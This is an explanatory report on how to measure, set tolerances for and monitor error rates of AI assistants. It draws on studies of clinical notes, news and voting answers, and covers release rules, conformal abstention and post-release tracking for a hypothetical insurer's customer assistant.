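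In the study by Asgari and colleagues, an average note had 0.64 major omissions and 0.19 major hallucinations, so a team that worked only on hallucination would miss the larger source of major errors. The researchers conclude that hallucinations are more likely than omissions to lead to harm, which is true of any single error but doesn't account for how many more major omissions there were. The omission rate also looks lower than it should because its denominator includes every greeting and pleasantry in the transcript.

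The 1.47 per cent figure pools 18 experiments of 25 notes each, most of them with different prompts or workflows, so it does not describe any one system. In one experiment, GPT-4 first extracted a list of facts and then wrote the note from that list. This experiment produced 54 hallucinations, more than a quarter of the total across all 18.

The two best experiments did much better. One had 1 major hallucination and 10 major omissions in its 25 notes, and the other had 2 major hallucinations and no major omissions. But the team chose these two after trying many prompts on what appear to be the same 25 consultations, so the prompts may suit those consultations better than others. By the 3/n rule, finding no major omissions in 25 notes is also compatible with a true rate of up to about 12 per cent of notes.

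In the preprint, Asgari and colleagues list Tortus AI as their affiliation, and they took their baseline prompts from the company's own product. They therefore had an interest in low error rates, although they also published their failed experiments. They tested only a June 2023 version of GPT-4 and suggest extending the work to other models.

Few comparable studies assess harm. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a 2026 checklist for reporting research on medical summaries, cites a review of 30 studies, only one of which analysed the risks to patients. It gives reported hallucination rates ranging from 1.47 to 61.6 per cent, the lowest of which matches Asgari and colleagues' figure. *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* covers 100 emergency visits and rates the average error's potential for harm as low, but an average can hide a few dangerous errors among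 many trivial ones.

### Answers about the news

The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, ran the largest of these studies with the BBC. In the study, *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), journalists from 22 broadcasters in 18 countries graded more than 3,000 answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. They judged accuracy, sourcing, context, and whether the assistant separated opinion from fact.

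The EBU–BBC study found that 45 per cent of AI assistants' answers about news had at least one significant issue. According to the EBU (2025), 31 per cent had serious sourcing problems and 20 per cent had major accuracy problems, including hallucinated and outdated information. Those two figures add up to 51, which is 6 more than 45, so at least 6 per cent of answers had both. When problems of any kind are counted, The News International's *AI assistants distort news in nearly half their responses, EBU–BBC study finds* reports a rate of 81 per cent.

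The failure rate for the same answers is therefore 20, 45 or 81 per cent, and 20 is the closest to a hallucination rate. Advanced Television's *Study* (2025) overstates the result in its headline, which has AI misrepresenting "news content 45% of the time", because an accurate answer with a missing attribution has a sourcing problem but doesn't misrepresent the news.

Journalists are well qualified to judge such answers, but their employers are not neutral, because the assistants draw on the employers' reporting and the EBU was pressing regulators to act. The study followed up BBC research published in February 2025, and the EBU said it was looking for ways to continue the work on a rolling basis.

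In a separate 2026 study of newer assistants, the company Forum AI put more than 3,100 questions to ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok. Bloomberg's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports that 90 per cent of the answers about elections failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources, and nearly 36 per cent contained a factual error. Forum AI used different questions, a different rule and a partly different set of assistants from the EBU, so these results don't show that assistants got worse after the EBU's 20 per cent. The Star's *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026) reports that Anthropic, which makes Claude, said it would welcome a chance to review the underlying data.

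### Voting rules and the dispute over Claude

Questions about how to vote have official answers, so they are easier to grade than questions about the news. But deadlines and polling places differ between states, counties and precincts and change with every election, according to States United's *AI and Elections*, so the questions are still hard for a chatbot to answer.

Just before the US midterms of November 2026, NPR reported on a test of seven chatbots that the consultancy Dewey Square Group ran for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good (McQue, 2026, *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*). In October, 13.9 per cent of answers about voting logistics were wrong or outdated, and 5.9 per cent contained errors that could mislead a voter, for example into missing a deadline. Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists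 Before Midterms* (2026) summarises the NPR story.

Error rates for individual chatbots differed widely from the average. Claude gave wrong or outdated answers one time in three, Copilot one in four and ChatGPT one in ten. If every chatbot answered the same number of questions, the five other than Claude and Copilot averaged about 8 per cent. Bot Mutiny's summary does not give the number of questions, so confidence intervals can't be calculated for these rates.

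Anthropic objected that IFPG had done part of its research through an API, the interface developers use to connect their software to a model. Some of Claude's safeguards may therefore have been inactive. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) mentions measures that direct people to accurate voting information, and a company may well apply those only in its own app. IFPG replied that it had compared Claude's API and web answers internally and found them similar.

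The strength of that comparison depends on the number of questions. With 50 each way, chance alone could explain a difference between 33 and 20 per cent. Running a few hundred questions through both on the same day and publishing the counts would probably show whether the difference is real. The insurer can avoid such a dispute by testing its assistant through the chat window customers use.

Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) reports that about 0.5 per cent of US conversations on Claude's consumer app were about elections or voting in a week in September, and more than 5 per cent on Election Day. The same error rate would therefore affect many more people on Election Day, when they had the least time to check.

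### A better-documented voting test

In June 2026, De la Fuente, Read and Benzoni tested six models for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), a research organisation (*Chatbots and the Ballot Box*, 2026). They wrote 15 ordinary voter questions for each of ten states and compiled a full reference answer to each question. A language model flagged possible errors in the models' answers, and seven analysts then graded those answers by hand.

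Of the 900 answers in English, 71 per cent were accurate and complete, about 16 per cent were incomplete, 6 per cent were outdated and 6 per cent were otherwise inaccurate. GPT-5.5 did best, with 89 per cent accurate and complete, and Meta's Muse Spark did worst, with 61 per cent. In Spanish, only 55 per cent of answers overall were accurate and complete, so an insurer that tests only in English could underestimate how often its system fails in other languages.

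De la Fuente and colleagues say that 12 per cent of the English answers could meaningfully mislead a voter. That figure excludes incomplete answers, which their grading guide defines as correct at the core but still able to lead to a rejected ballot, a missed deadline or a wasted trip to the polls. By that definition, all of the faulty answers, 29 per cent of the total, could lose someone their vote.

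In ISD's test, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave wrong or incomplete answers to 36 per cent of the English questions. That is close to IFPG's one in three but doesn't confirm it, because IFPG didn't count incomplete answers. ISD reached five of the six models through APIs, though with web search switched on, so its test doesn't show whether Claude's app does better. ISD ran each question only once, and chose the ten states partly because their rules had recently changed or were in dispute.

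The two voting tests are the most recent of these studies but may already be out of date. OpenAI and Anthropic have released newer models since June, and Microsoft says it has improved Copilot's answers about elections. IFPG is still testing, so its later results may show whether the October rates have fallen.

### Why the percentages cannot be ranked

| Study and systems | Failure condition | Denominator | Graders | Failure rate | Main criticism |
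|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Magesh and colleagues: three legal tools, spring 2024 | A false statement, or a citation that does not support the claim | 202 answers per tool | Legal experts on the team | 17% to 33% | Deliberately hard questions and no severity grades |
| Asgari and colleagues: GPT-4, 2023 version | A note sentence without support in the transcript | 12,999 note sentences | Two doctors per note, then a senior clinician | 1.47% | A vendor's study that pools 18 experiments |
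| Asgari and colleagues: the same notes | A relevant transcript sentence missing from the note | 49,590 transcript sentences | The same doctors | 3.45% | Denominator includes irrelevant sentences |
| EBU: four assistants, 2025 | At least one significant issue | More than 3,000 answers | Journalists at public broadcasters | 45% | Combines sourcing with accuracy |
| IFPG, reported by McQue: seven chatbots, October 2026 | Wrong or outdated information | Answers about voting logistics | Researchers working for IFPG | 13.9% | Partly tested through an API |
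| De la Fuente and colleagues: six models, June 2026 | Inaccurate, outdated or incomplete information | 900 answers in English | Seven analysts, with a language model's help | 29% | High-risk states, and mostly tested through APIs |

GPT-4's failure rate in the clinic is less than a tenth of that of Lexis+ AI, a specialist legal tool, but the difference in units alone could explain the gap. The clinical notes averaged 29 sentences, so if hallucinations fell independently, the share of notes with at least one would be 1 − (1 − 0.0147)²⁹, or about 35 per cent, slightly worse than Westlaw's tool. The true share is probably lower, because one bad experiment produced so many of the errors, but counting by note still removes most of GPT-4's apparent advantage.

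The studies also treat omissions differently. Asgari and colleagues count them separately, and ISD counts them as failures. Magesh and colleagues count an answer as correct even if it addresses only part of the question. The answer "Your policy covers burst pipes", which omits the exclusion for empty homes, could therefore pass under Magesh and colleagues' rule and fail under ISD's.

The studies also differ in what they check answers against. A clinical note passes if it matches the transcript, even when the patient misremembered a dose, but a legal answer has to match current law, so a tool that accurately repeats an overruled case fails.

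Even with identical rules, the questions would differ in difficulty. Lexis+ AI was tested on questions chosen to be hard, and nobody knows what its error rate would be in ordinary work. Nobody knows, either, how those two rates would compare with the insurer's 2 per cent of serious failures in a random sample of customer questions.

Comparisons within a study are much safer, because the systems get the same questions and graders. This makes the gaps between Lexis+ AI and Westlaw's tool, and between GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in ISD's test, informative. To compare its assistant with a rival product, the insurer should put the same customer questions to both and have the same claims handlers grade the answers without knowing which product each came from.

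## Setting the acceptable error rate

Comparing the assistant with a rival shows which is better, but both could be too unreliable to release, so the insurer still has to decide how many failures it will accept. NIST leaves that decision to the organisation, and NIST's *Framing Risk* (2023) adds that tolerances are likely to shift as systems, policies and norms change.

### Appetite and tolerance

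NIST's cybersecurity guidance on enterprise risk is more practical. *Identifying and Estimating Cybersecurity Risk for Enterprise Risk Management* (Quinn, Ivy and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two ideas that people often confuse. *Risk appetite* is the broad amount and type of risk that senior leaders will accept to meet their objectives. *Risk tolerance* applies that appetite to a particular activity, in terms specific enough to check. The first two examples below come from that report, and the third is invented.

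| Organisation | Appetite | Tolerance |
|---|---|---|
| Retailer | Disruption to customer-facing websites must be minimal | Outages of up to 4 hours for no more than 5% of customers |
| University | Some loss of laptops is expected, but no loss of sensitive data is acceptable | Students may lose up to 10% of laptops, if the university bans sensitive data from them |
| The insurer | Wrong answers may inconvenience customers but should very rarely cost them money or rights | Serious failures in no more than 1% of answers |

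The insurer's board can agree on the risk appetite without knowing what a failure condition is, but its engineers need the risk tolerance because "very rarely" is too vague to test an assistant against.

### Choosing the number before the test

If managers see a failure rate of 2 per cent before they choose a tolerance, a tolerance of 2.5 per cent will start to look reasonable. By then the project will have a budget and a launch date, and someone will argue that the failure rate is acceptable because customers rarely complain.

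The insurer should also fix the sample size and the number of attempts in advance. Suppose the assistant's true error rate is exactly equal to the tolerance of 1 per cent, and the test would pass such an assistant 5 per cent of the time. If the engineers changed nothing and kept drawing new samples, the chance of passing at least one of ten tests would be 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 per cent.

Quinn and colleagues allow the people running a system to go back to their managers and revisit the tolerance if nothing can bring a risk within it. This is realistic, since the original number may have been a poor guess, but it can also turn any tolerance into a formality. A sensible restriction is to change the tolerance only in response to new information about the consequences of failures or the alternatives, not because a test result was inconvenient. Someone outside the project should approve the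 change, and it should apply only to later tests.

### Expected loss

One way to derive a tolerance is to estimate how much failures cost. Suppose the insurer grades a sample of answers and finds that 2 per cent have minor failures, which cost customers $5 each on average, and another 2 per cent have serious failures, which cost $400 each. In a month of 10,000 answers, the minor failures cost 200 × $5 = $1,000 and the serious ones cost 200 × $400 = $80,000.

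An overall failure rate of 4 per cent does not show this difference. If the engineers cut it to 3 per cent, customers could save $500 or $40,000 a month, depending on which kind of failure became rarer.

The FAIR Institute's *Bridging the Gap Between Cyber and Enterprise Risk*, a comment on drafts in the same NIST series, recommends stating risk in money wherever feasible, so that decisions are easier to defend. The institute promotes this method, but the recommendation is reasonable, because a manager who has to choose between fixing opening hours and fixing exclusions needs a common unit.

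To set a tolerance, the insurer has to compare these prices with the cost of not using the assistant. Suppose a call-centre worker costs $6 per question and gives a seriously wrong answer 1.5 per cent of the time. The expected harm adds 0.015 × $400, or $6, for a total of $12 per question. If the assistant costs almost nothing to run and minor failures are ignored, it breaks even when its serious failure rate is 12/400, or 3 per cent.

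At a 3 per cent error rate, 300 customers a month would get a seriously wrong answer, compared with 150 from the call centre. The insurer would save $60,000 in wages, and its customers would lose an extra $60,000. These amounts balance only if a dollar saved by the insurer makes up for a dollar lost by a customer. If the insurer doesn't intend to compensate those customers, it shouldn't accept a 3 per cent error rate.

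The cost estimates are also uncertain. The break-even rate is 3.9 per cent if a serious failure costs $250 on average, and 2.5 per cent if it costs $600. An average also doesn't show whether a few failures account for most of the loss. The $80,000 could come from 199 failures of $100 each and one of about $60,000, and a random sample of 600 answers would have only a 6 per cent chance of including the $60,000 failure. Expected loss is therefore useful for deciding which failures to fix first, but it is a poor basis for deciding how many to allow.

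### The human baseline

The insurer could instead require the assistant to do no worse than the call centre. This avoids putting a price on harm and addresses customers' main concern, which is whether the change leaves them better off. NIST says that systems that replace or assist people need some baseline of this kind, but warns that it is difficult to systematise because AI systems perform tasks differently from people.

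The first difficulty is measuring the error rate on calls. Suppose the 1.5 per cent came from claims handlers who graded 600 recorded calls under the same conditions as the assistant's answers and found 9 serious failures. The 95 per cent confidence interval would then run from about 0.8 to 2.8 per cent. The callers may also have asked harder questions than the assistant gets, if people with easy ones had already found the answer on the website.

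The same error rate can also lead to different patterns of harm. A worker who misreads clause 14 misleads only their own callers, and a colleague may overhear and correct them. If the assistant misreads it, every customer who asks about an empty home could get the same wrong answer on the same day. On the other hand, some customers, such as someone reading a policy at two in the morning, would never have phoned. Without the assistant, they would rely on their own reading of clause 14, which is probably less accurate than the worker's or the assistant's.

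The existing process may be bad. An insurer whose call centre was wrong 10 per cent of the time could use this method to justify an assistant that was wrong 9 per cent of the time. The baseline works best as an upper limit, and the insurer has other reasons to set a lower rate.

### Legal duties and the case of US banks

Legal and professional duties take priority over both calculations, because managers can't change a limit that a regulator has set. But a duty to take reasonable care or to avoid misleading customers doesn't include a permitted error rate. It is also usually owed to each customer, so someone who lost $5,000 because of a wrong answer can still have a complaint even if 99 other people got a right one.

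US banking is a useful test of how specific a regulator will be. In April 2026, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced their 2011 guidance on model risk, which covers how banks develop, check and use quantitative models. The OCC bulletin introducing the new guidance, *Model Risk Management* (2026), excludes generative and agentic AI as "novel and rapidly evolving". The guidance is not enforceable, even for the models it covers.

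Banks are supposed to use their own risk management to determine the controls for excluded tools, according to a passage quoted in American Banker's *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*. Another opinion piece, American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, accepts that the old framework didn't fit these systems but argues that the risk lies in removing it without a replacement. Tolomia (2026), citing Reuters, reports that AI had become a standing topic in routine OCC and Federal Reserve examinations, although neither agency had mandated specific practices.

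The OCC partly filled the gap on 4 November with a framework for its examiners, announced in the OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026). The framework applies mainly to generative and agentic systems. Its main principle is that controls could increase with the consequences of failure, however sophisticated the technology is. In the OCC's example, a simple agent that can initiate transactions may be riskier than an advanced model that only helps with internal drafts.

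The OCC's framework has separate components on performance monitoring and testing. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a law firm's summary, reports that banks may calibrate their metrics and thresholds to a system's potential consequences, autonomy, expected variability and rate of change. Monitoring may address both average performance and rare events that could cause material harm. The summary gives no error rate for either. A bank should check the monitoring and testing components themselves, but they probably don't give one either, because the OCC says in an appendix to its regulations that it intends to limit numerical thresholds and other "bright-lines" in supervisory guidance.

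None of this binds the insurer, which isn't a bank, but the OCC's approach supports two of the insurer's choices. The OCC looks at rare, harmful events as well as the average, which is a reason to keep serious failures separate from minor ones. It also tells examiners that banks need not define a separate risk appetite for these systems, because the risks belong in existing categories such as compliance. By the same reasoning, the insurer should accept the same risk of misleading customers whether the wrong answer comes from software or from a person on the telephone.

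### A cap for each severity grade

The last method sets a separate limit for each grade of failure. The insurer could allow serious failures in up to 1 per cent of answers and minor failures in up to 5 per cent. Fewer errors about opening hours then can't offset more errors about coverage limits, and the insurer doesn't have to decide how many wrong telephone numbers are as bad as one lost right of appeal.

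A failure that costs $99 is minor and one that costs $100 is serious, while failures that cost $100 and $60,000 count the same. When the number of serious failures nears the cap, graders may also start estimating borderline losses at just under $100. Having someone who doesn't know the running total assign the grades would help prevent this.

A third grade for losses above $10,000 would separate the worst failures from the rest, but a cap on very rare failures is hard to test. To show that such failures affect fewer than 1 in 10,000 answers, handlers would need to grade about 30,000 answers, or three months of traffic, and find no such failures.

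The insurer adopts the caps of 1 and 5 per cent. It sets the cap on serious failures below the call centre's 1.5 per cent because the assistant can repeat one mistake many times. At the 1 per cent cap, 100 customers a month would get a seriously wrong answer and lose about $40,000 between them. Another insurer could justify a cap of 0.5 or 1.5 per cent, but it would also have to justify the number of customers who would get seriously wrong answers at that rate.

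### The release rule

The insurer releases a version of the assistant only if the one-sided 95 per cent upper confidence limit for its serious failure rate is below the tolerance. If the true rate were at that limit, a sample would have only a 5 per cent chance of containing so few failures.

The first version has 12 serious failures in 600 answers. It fails because its observed rate of 2 per cent is above the tolerance of 1 per cent, and the upper limit is higher still, at about 3.2 per cent. The engineers find that the assistant often overlooks exclusions, and they fix the problem. Handlers then grade 1,000 answers to new questions and find 3 serious failures. The upper limit falls to about 0.8 per cent, so the new version passes.

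A version can fail even when its observed rate is below the tolerance. With 5 failures in 1,000 answers, the observed rate would be 0.5 per cent, but the upper limit would be just over 1 per cent, so the version would fail.

| Answers graded | Most serious failures allowed | Chance of passing if the true rate is 0.5% |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 0 | 22% |
| 600 | 1 | 20% |
| 1,000 | 4 | 44% |
| 2,400 | 15 | 84% |

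The right-hand column shows the main argument against the rule, which is that an assistant with half the permitted failure rate would fail a test of 1,000 answers more often than not. The insurer can make this less likely by grading more answers. Grading 2,400 answers at $4 each costs $9,600, which is small compared with the monthly cost of the failures.

A more lenient rule would release the assistant unless the *lower* limit was above the tolerance. This would reward careless testing. With 2 failures in 100 answers, the lower limit is only 0.55 per cent, so an assistant with a true failure rate of 5 per cent could easily be released because too few answers had been tested.

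Delaying a release also has a drawback, because customers keep using a call centre that is seriously wrong 1.5 per cent of the time. If the evidence is promising but based on too few graded answers, the insurer could offer the assistant to a tenth of its customers and have handlers grade its answers until the sample is large enough.

If the engineers can't reduce the risk enough, the insurer can transfer it or avoid it. Transferring it usually means buying insurance, which would protect the company's finances but wouldn't make the assistant's answers more accurate. This coverage may also be hard to get. According to the second American Banker piece, standard endorsements now let carriers exclude generative AI from commercial general liability policies. The most useful way for the insurer to avoid the risk is to stop the assistant from answering questions it is likely to get wrong.

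### Tuning abstention to meet a target

The assistant can hand doubtful questions to a person. *Conformal risk control* is a statistical method for deciding how doubtful a question has to be. Abbasi-Yadkori, Kuzborskij and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention*, apply it to language models. The insurer could use their method as follows:

1. Collect a calibration set of, say, 999 customer questions.
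2. Have the assistant answer each question ten times, and keep the answer that agrees with the most others. Its score is the number of the other nine that agree with it.
3. Have claims handlers grade the 999 answers that were kept.
4. For each possible threshold, count the serious failures among the answers that score at least that much. The assistant would abstain on the rest.
5. Choose the lowest threshold that satisfies

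(W + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α

where W is the number of serious failures, n is the number of calibration questions and α is the target rate. With 999 questions and a target of 1 per cent, W can be at most 9.

In the invented results below, the monthly cost is $400 for each serious failure by the assistant plus $12 for each question it hands over to the call centre. The $12 includes the cost of the call centre's own errors.

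| Lowest score the assistant will answer on | Questions answered, of 999 | Serious failures | (W + 1) / (n + 1) | Monthly cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (answers everything) | 999 | 20 | 2.1% | $80,000 |
| 6 | 910 | 11 | 1.2% | $55,000 |
| 7 | 870 | 9 | 1.0% | $52,000 |
| 8 | 750 | 6 | 0.7% | $54,000 |
| 9 | 640 | 3 | 0.4% | $55,000 |

A threshold of 7 is the lowest that meets the target. The assistant would decline 13 per cent of questions, or about 1,300 a month. Costs barely differ between thresholds of 6 and 9, so the insurer can be cautious. However, the questions the assistant hands over are probably harder than average, and the call centre may get more than 1.5 per cent of them wrong.

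The method guarantees that the chance of a wrong answer to a new question is at most α, averaged over the calibration sets the insurer might have drawn. The guarantee holds even if the score predicts accuracy poorly, but the assistant then abstains more. Like semantic entropy, this score misses errors that the model repeats every time. If an outdated document led to 10 wrong answers on which all ten attempts agreed, only a threshold at which the assistant answered nothing would meet the target.

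The target applies to an average failure rate, but the release test requires strong evidence about this particular version. At a threshold of 7, the true failure rate might well be 0.9 per cent, which meets the target, yet an assistant with that rate would have only about a 5 per cent chance of passing the release test on 1,000 answers. The engineers should therefore aim well below the tolerance. With a target of 0.4 per cent, they would choose a threshold of 9. If the true rate were then 0.4 per cent, the assistant would pass about 63 per cent of the time, but it would decline 36 per cent of its questions.

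The guarantee also concerns wrong answers as a share of all questions asked. *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (2026) argues that safe abstention requires controlling the error rate among the answers a system gives. At a threshold of 9, 3 of the 640 answers given are wrong, or 0.47 per cent, compared with 0.3 per cent of all questions.

The error rate among answers given is harder to control mathematically. Raising the threshold can never increase the number of wrong answers, but it can increase their share if the answers it removes are right. The standard proof requires a loss that never rises with the threshold. *Conformal Risk Control* (2022) shows that without this property the true risk can exceed the target by an arbitrary amount. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) provides a guarantee for such cases if the calibration set is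 large enough relative to the number of thresholds considered. The insurer has only ten thresholds, which makes this condition easier to meet.

### Removing doubtful claims

Declining a whole question discards the parts of the answer that were right. *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees* (Mohri and Hashimoto, 2024) introduces *conformal factuality*, a method that splits an answer into claims, scores the model's confidence in each, and removes only the claims that score below a threshold.

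To set the threshold, they find the lowest safe value for each calibration question, meaning that everything left in the answer is correct at that value and at all higher ones. They then take the

⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉th smallest

of these n values, where the brackets mean rounding up. With 99 questions and a target error rate of 10 per cent, this is the 90th smallest. On average, at least 90 per cent of filtered answers will then contain no errors. An answer from which the method has removed everything counts as correct.

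In their tests on GPT-4, the share of fully correct biographies rose from 30 to 80 per cent and the share of correct answers to mathematics problems from 75 to 95 per cent, while most of the claims were kept. Later results on questions that require combining several documents are less encouraging. *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) tested two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-4o-mini, on three sets of questions.

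| Target for fully supported answers | Share achieved | Claims kept | Answers with anything left |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filtering | 56% to 76% | all | all |
| 90% | 89% to 91% | 20% to 60% | 32% to 78% |
| 95% | 96% to 97% | 4% to 31% | 10% to 51% |

The method met its targets or came very close, but in the worst case it left nine in ten answers blank. Current models make fewer errors and would presumably leave far fewer answers blank. However, the insurer's tolerance corresponds to a target of 99 per cent, which is stricter than either of the method's targets.

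A more basic problem for the insurer is that the method can turn a correct answer into a serious failure. Suppose the assistant writes, "Your policy covers burst pipes, unless the home has been empty for more than 30 days", and the method removes the second half because the model is unsure about the number of days. The remaining text, "Your policy covers burst pipes", fails the insurer's condition on omissions. *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling* (2026) notes that claims often depend on one another, so developers may have a language model rewrite the remaining text to make it coherent, and the rewriting can introduce new false claims. For questions about cover, handing over the whole question is safer than removing part of the answer.

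Both methods assume that calibration questions and live questions are *exchangeable*, meaning roughly that they come from the same mixture and their order doesn't matter. *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (2026) warns that a change in how people phrase their questions, or in the underlying model, can break this assumption. After a storm, the insurer might get ten times as many questions about flood exclusions, and the guarantee from a threshold calibrated in a quiet month would no longer hold. If the engineers know how the mixture has changed, they can give the flood questions in the calibration set more weight. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* extends its analysis to this kind of reweighting. If the engineers replace the model, they need to calibrate again.

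### Errors with no acceptable rate

A tolerance of 1 per cent allows 100 serious failures a month, and many people would object to writing that down. One such failure would be the assistant telling a customer to wait at home for the assessor while water rises towards the fuse box. No manager would sign a document accepting that answer even twice a year. A written limit can also become a target, so that engineers stop trying to reduce the failure rate once it reaches 0.9 per cent.

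NIST warns that trying to eliminate risk entirely can be counterproductive, because some failures will happen anyway and the effort takes resources away from worse problems. Testing also can't show that the failure rate is zero. Even after 3,000 answers without a failure, the assistant could still fail 10 times a month. An insurer that releases the assistant under a zero-tolerance policy has therefore accepted some failure rate without knowing what it is.

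This reply is correct, but it doesn't make the rate acceptable. The insurer can bar the assistant from answering the questions that lead to the worst errors. NIST says that where severe harms are occurring, deployment should cease safely until the organisation can manage the risk.

The university in Quinn and colleagues' example takes a similar approach to its sensitive data, which it has no appetite for losing. It bans such data from students' laptops instead of estimating an acceptable number of leaks, and can then tolerate losing one laptop in ten. The insurer could likewise send every message that mentions danger to a person directly to an emergency telephone line.

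The filter that recognises those messages will have its own failure rate. If 50 arrive each month and the filter misses 2 per cent, one a month will reach the assistant. If the assistant answers 2 per cent of those dangerously, that will happen about once every four years. The true rate is probably higher, because a message worded too strangely for the filter to recognise may also be harder for the assistant to answer safely. The insurer can still refuse to accept even one dangerous answer as a tolerable error. After a single confirmed case, it should take the assistant offline until the engineers have found the cause.

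## Tracking the rate after release

The version of the assistant that passed the release test had 3 serious failures in 1,000 answers, a rate of 0.3 per cent. That rate applies to the questions, documents and model in use in the weeks when the handlers drew their sample, and all three will change.

MEASURE 3 calls for organisations to track risks over time, but there is little settled advice on how to do it. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a NIST report based on three workshops and 87 papers, calls best practices in this area "nascent". The gaps it lists include performance thresholds, reference labels and how often to check.

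### Why the old rate stops applying

Suppose 5 per cent of customers' questions are about coverage, and the assistant gets 2 per cent of those seriously wrong, compared with 0.2 per cent of the rest. The overall rate is about 0.3 per cent. After a storm, coverage questions rise to 20 per cent, and the overall rate rises to 0.56 per cent, although the rate for each kind of question hasn't changed. Real shifts can be larger, like the tenfold rise in the share of Claude conversations about elections by Election Day. Slow shifts are harder to notice. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), people had started using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which the company hadn't seen as much a year earlier.

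Documents also change, or fail to change when they should, as when the excess rose but the policy file stayed the same. On the open web, this can happen without the operator's oversight, as with the invented hot-dog championship in Google's AI summary.

The supplier may also change the model, or the systems that run it, without telling anyone. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes bugs from August and September 2025. One initially sent about 0.8 per cent of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to the wrong servers. A routine change on 29 August increased that share, which reached 16 per cent in the worst hour on 31 August. Anthropic's evaluations did not detect the decline in quality, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes.

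If the insurer's assistant had used that model and given seriously wrong answers to 10 per cent of misrouted questions, its overall rate of such answers would at first have risen only from 0.3 to 0.38 per cent. No sample of practical size would have revealed that increase. In the worst hour, the rate would have reached about 1.9 per cent.

In spring 2026, Anthropic traced another series of complaints to three changes in its programming tool, Claude Code. *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes one of them, an instruction to keep final responses to 100 words unless the task required more. Weeks of internal testing had shown no problem. A broader set of evaluations later showed a 3 per cent drop on one test, and Anthropic withdrew the instruction four days after releasing it. Businesses using the models through the API weren't affected. But the insurer's engineers could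 easily add a similar line to the assistant's instructions, and a shorter answer about burst pipes is more likely to leave out the exclusion for empty homes.

Users' growing trust can increase harm even if the failure rate stays the same. At 0.3 per cent, the assistant gives 30 seriously wrong answers a month. If a third of customers check the policy themselves at first and only a tenth do so a year later, the number of unchecked wrong answers rises from 20 to 27. There is little published evidence on this. Participants in the workshops that Rao and colleagues describe wanted to know how to document such changes in users' behaviour, and OpenAI gave no figures with its remark about personal advice.

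### Live samples and complaints

Each week, at a cost of $800, the claims handlers grade 200 answers drawn at random from everything the assistant produced. Only this sample counts toward the official failure rate. If the handlers added answers that customers had complained about, the rate would rise whenever the insurer made it easier to complain.

Complaints can reveal kinds of failure that nobody anticipated. User reports led Anthropic to the problems in both 2025 and 2026. But complaints are a poor measure of how often failures happen, because a customer has to notice an error before reporting it. A customer given the wrong closing time finds out on reaching a locked branch, but one wrongly told that their policy covers floods may not find out until there is a flood.

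Suppose the assistant gives 200 wrong closing times and 30 wrong answers about cover in a month. If 80 per cent of the customers given a wrong closing time notice within the month, and 5 per cent of those complain, the insurer gets 8 complaints. If 10 per cent of the customers given a wrong answer about cover notice, and 20 per cent of those complain, the insurer will probably get one complaint or none. The errors about cover are more plausible and more costly, but they barely appear in the complaints, even though customers who notice them are four times as likely to complain.

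Feedback buttons have the same weakness and some others. Rao and colleagues quote one participant who expected people to ignore pop-up surveys unless they were unhappy. A customer may also give a thumbs-up to a wrong answer because it was good news.

### Re-running a fixed test set

A weekly sample takes time to reveal a bad update, so the insurer also keeps a fixed set of 500 questions and runs it before adopting any new model, document collection or set of instructions. *Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) recommends grouping such questions by type of risk and blocking an update if any group falls below its required score. An overall score can hide a decline in one group. For example, if an update cuts failures on 400 general questions from 20 to 8 but raises them on 100 questions about exclusions from 2 to 10, total failures fall from 22 to 18 even though the new version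 fails five times as often on exclusions.

Chishti and colleagues tried the approach on seven Claude models with 25 programming prompts. Login and database code stayed stable across models, while tasks that required a strict output format varied more. One function written by Claude Sonnet 4 passed every test one day and failed one test the next, which they took as a sign of an unannounced change by the supplier. They ran each prompt only three to five times, so ordinary randomness could also explain the difference.

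*RADE* (2026), a framework for routing questions and handing them over to people, offers a simple measure of how much an update changes a system's behaviour:

D = share of test questions for which the type of outcome changes

The types of outcome include answering, abstaining and passing the question to a person. If 15 of the insurer's 500 questions change type between versions, D, the share that changed, is 3 per cent, and the engineers know which 15 to inspect. They should also run the old version twice, because some questions will change type by chance. Somebody still has to grade the answers, because D doesn't count a change from one answer to another. If the assistant used to give the excess as $500 and now gives it as $250, D stays at zero.

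*RADE* also recommends testing each update on a fresh set of questions, because a fixed set won't reflect changes in what customers ask. Suppliers don't announce every change, so the insurer should run the fixed set weekly. After the 2025 bugs, Anthropic promised to run quality evaluations continuously on the systems its customers use.

### An alarm rule

The weekly counts will vary by chance, so the insurer needs to decide in advance how many failures should prompt an investigation. *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models* (Xie, 2026) describes the general form of such a rule, in which the operator calculates a statistic from the results so far and raises an alarm when the statistic passes a limit. Lowering the limit detects real changes sooner but causes more false alarms.

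The insurer counts serious failures over four weeks, or 800 graded answers. At a rate of 0.3 per cent, it expects 800 × 0.003 = 2.4. When failures are rare and independent, the chance of seeing exactly k of them is approximately

P(k) = e⁻ᵐ × mᵏ / k!

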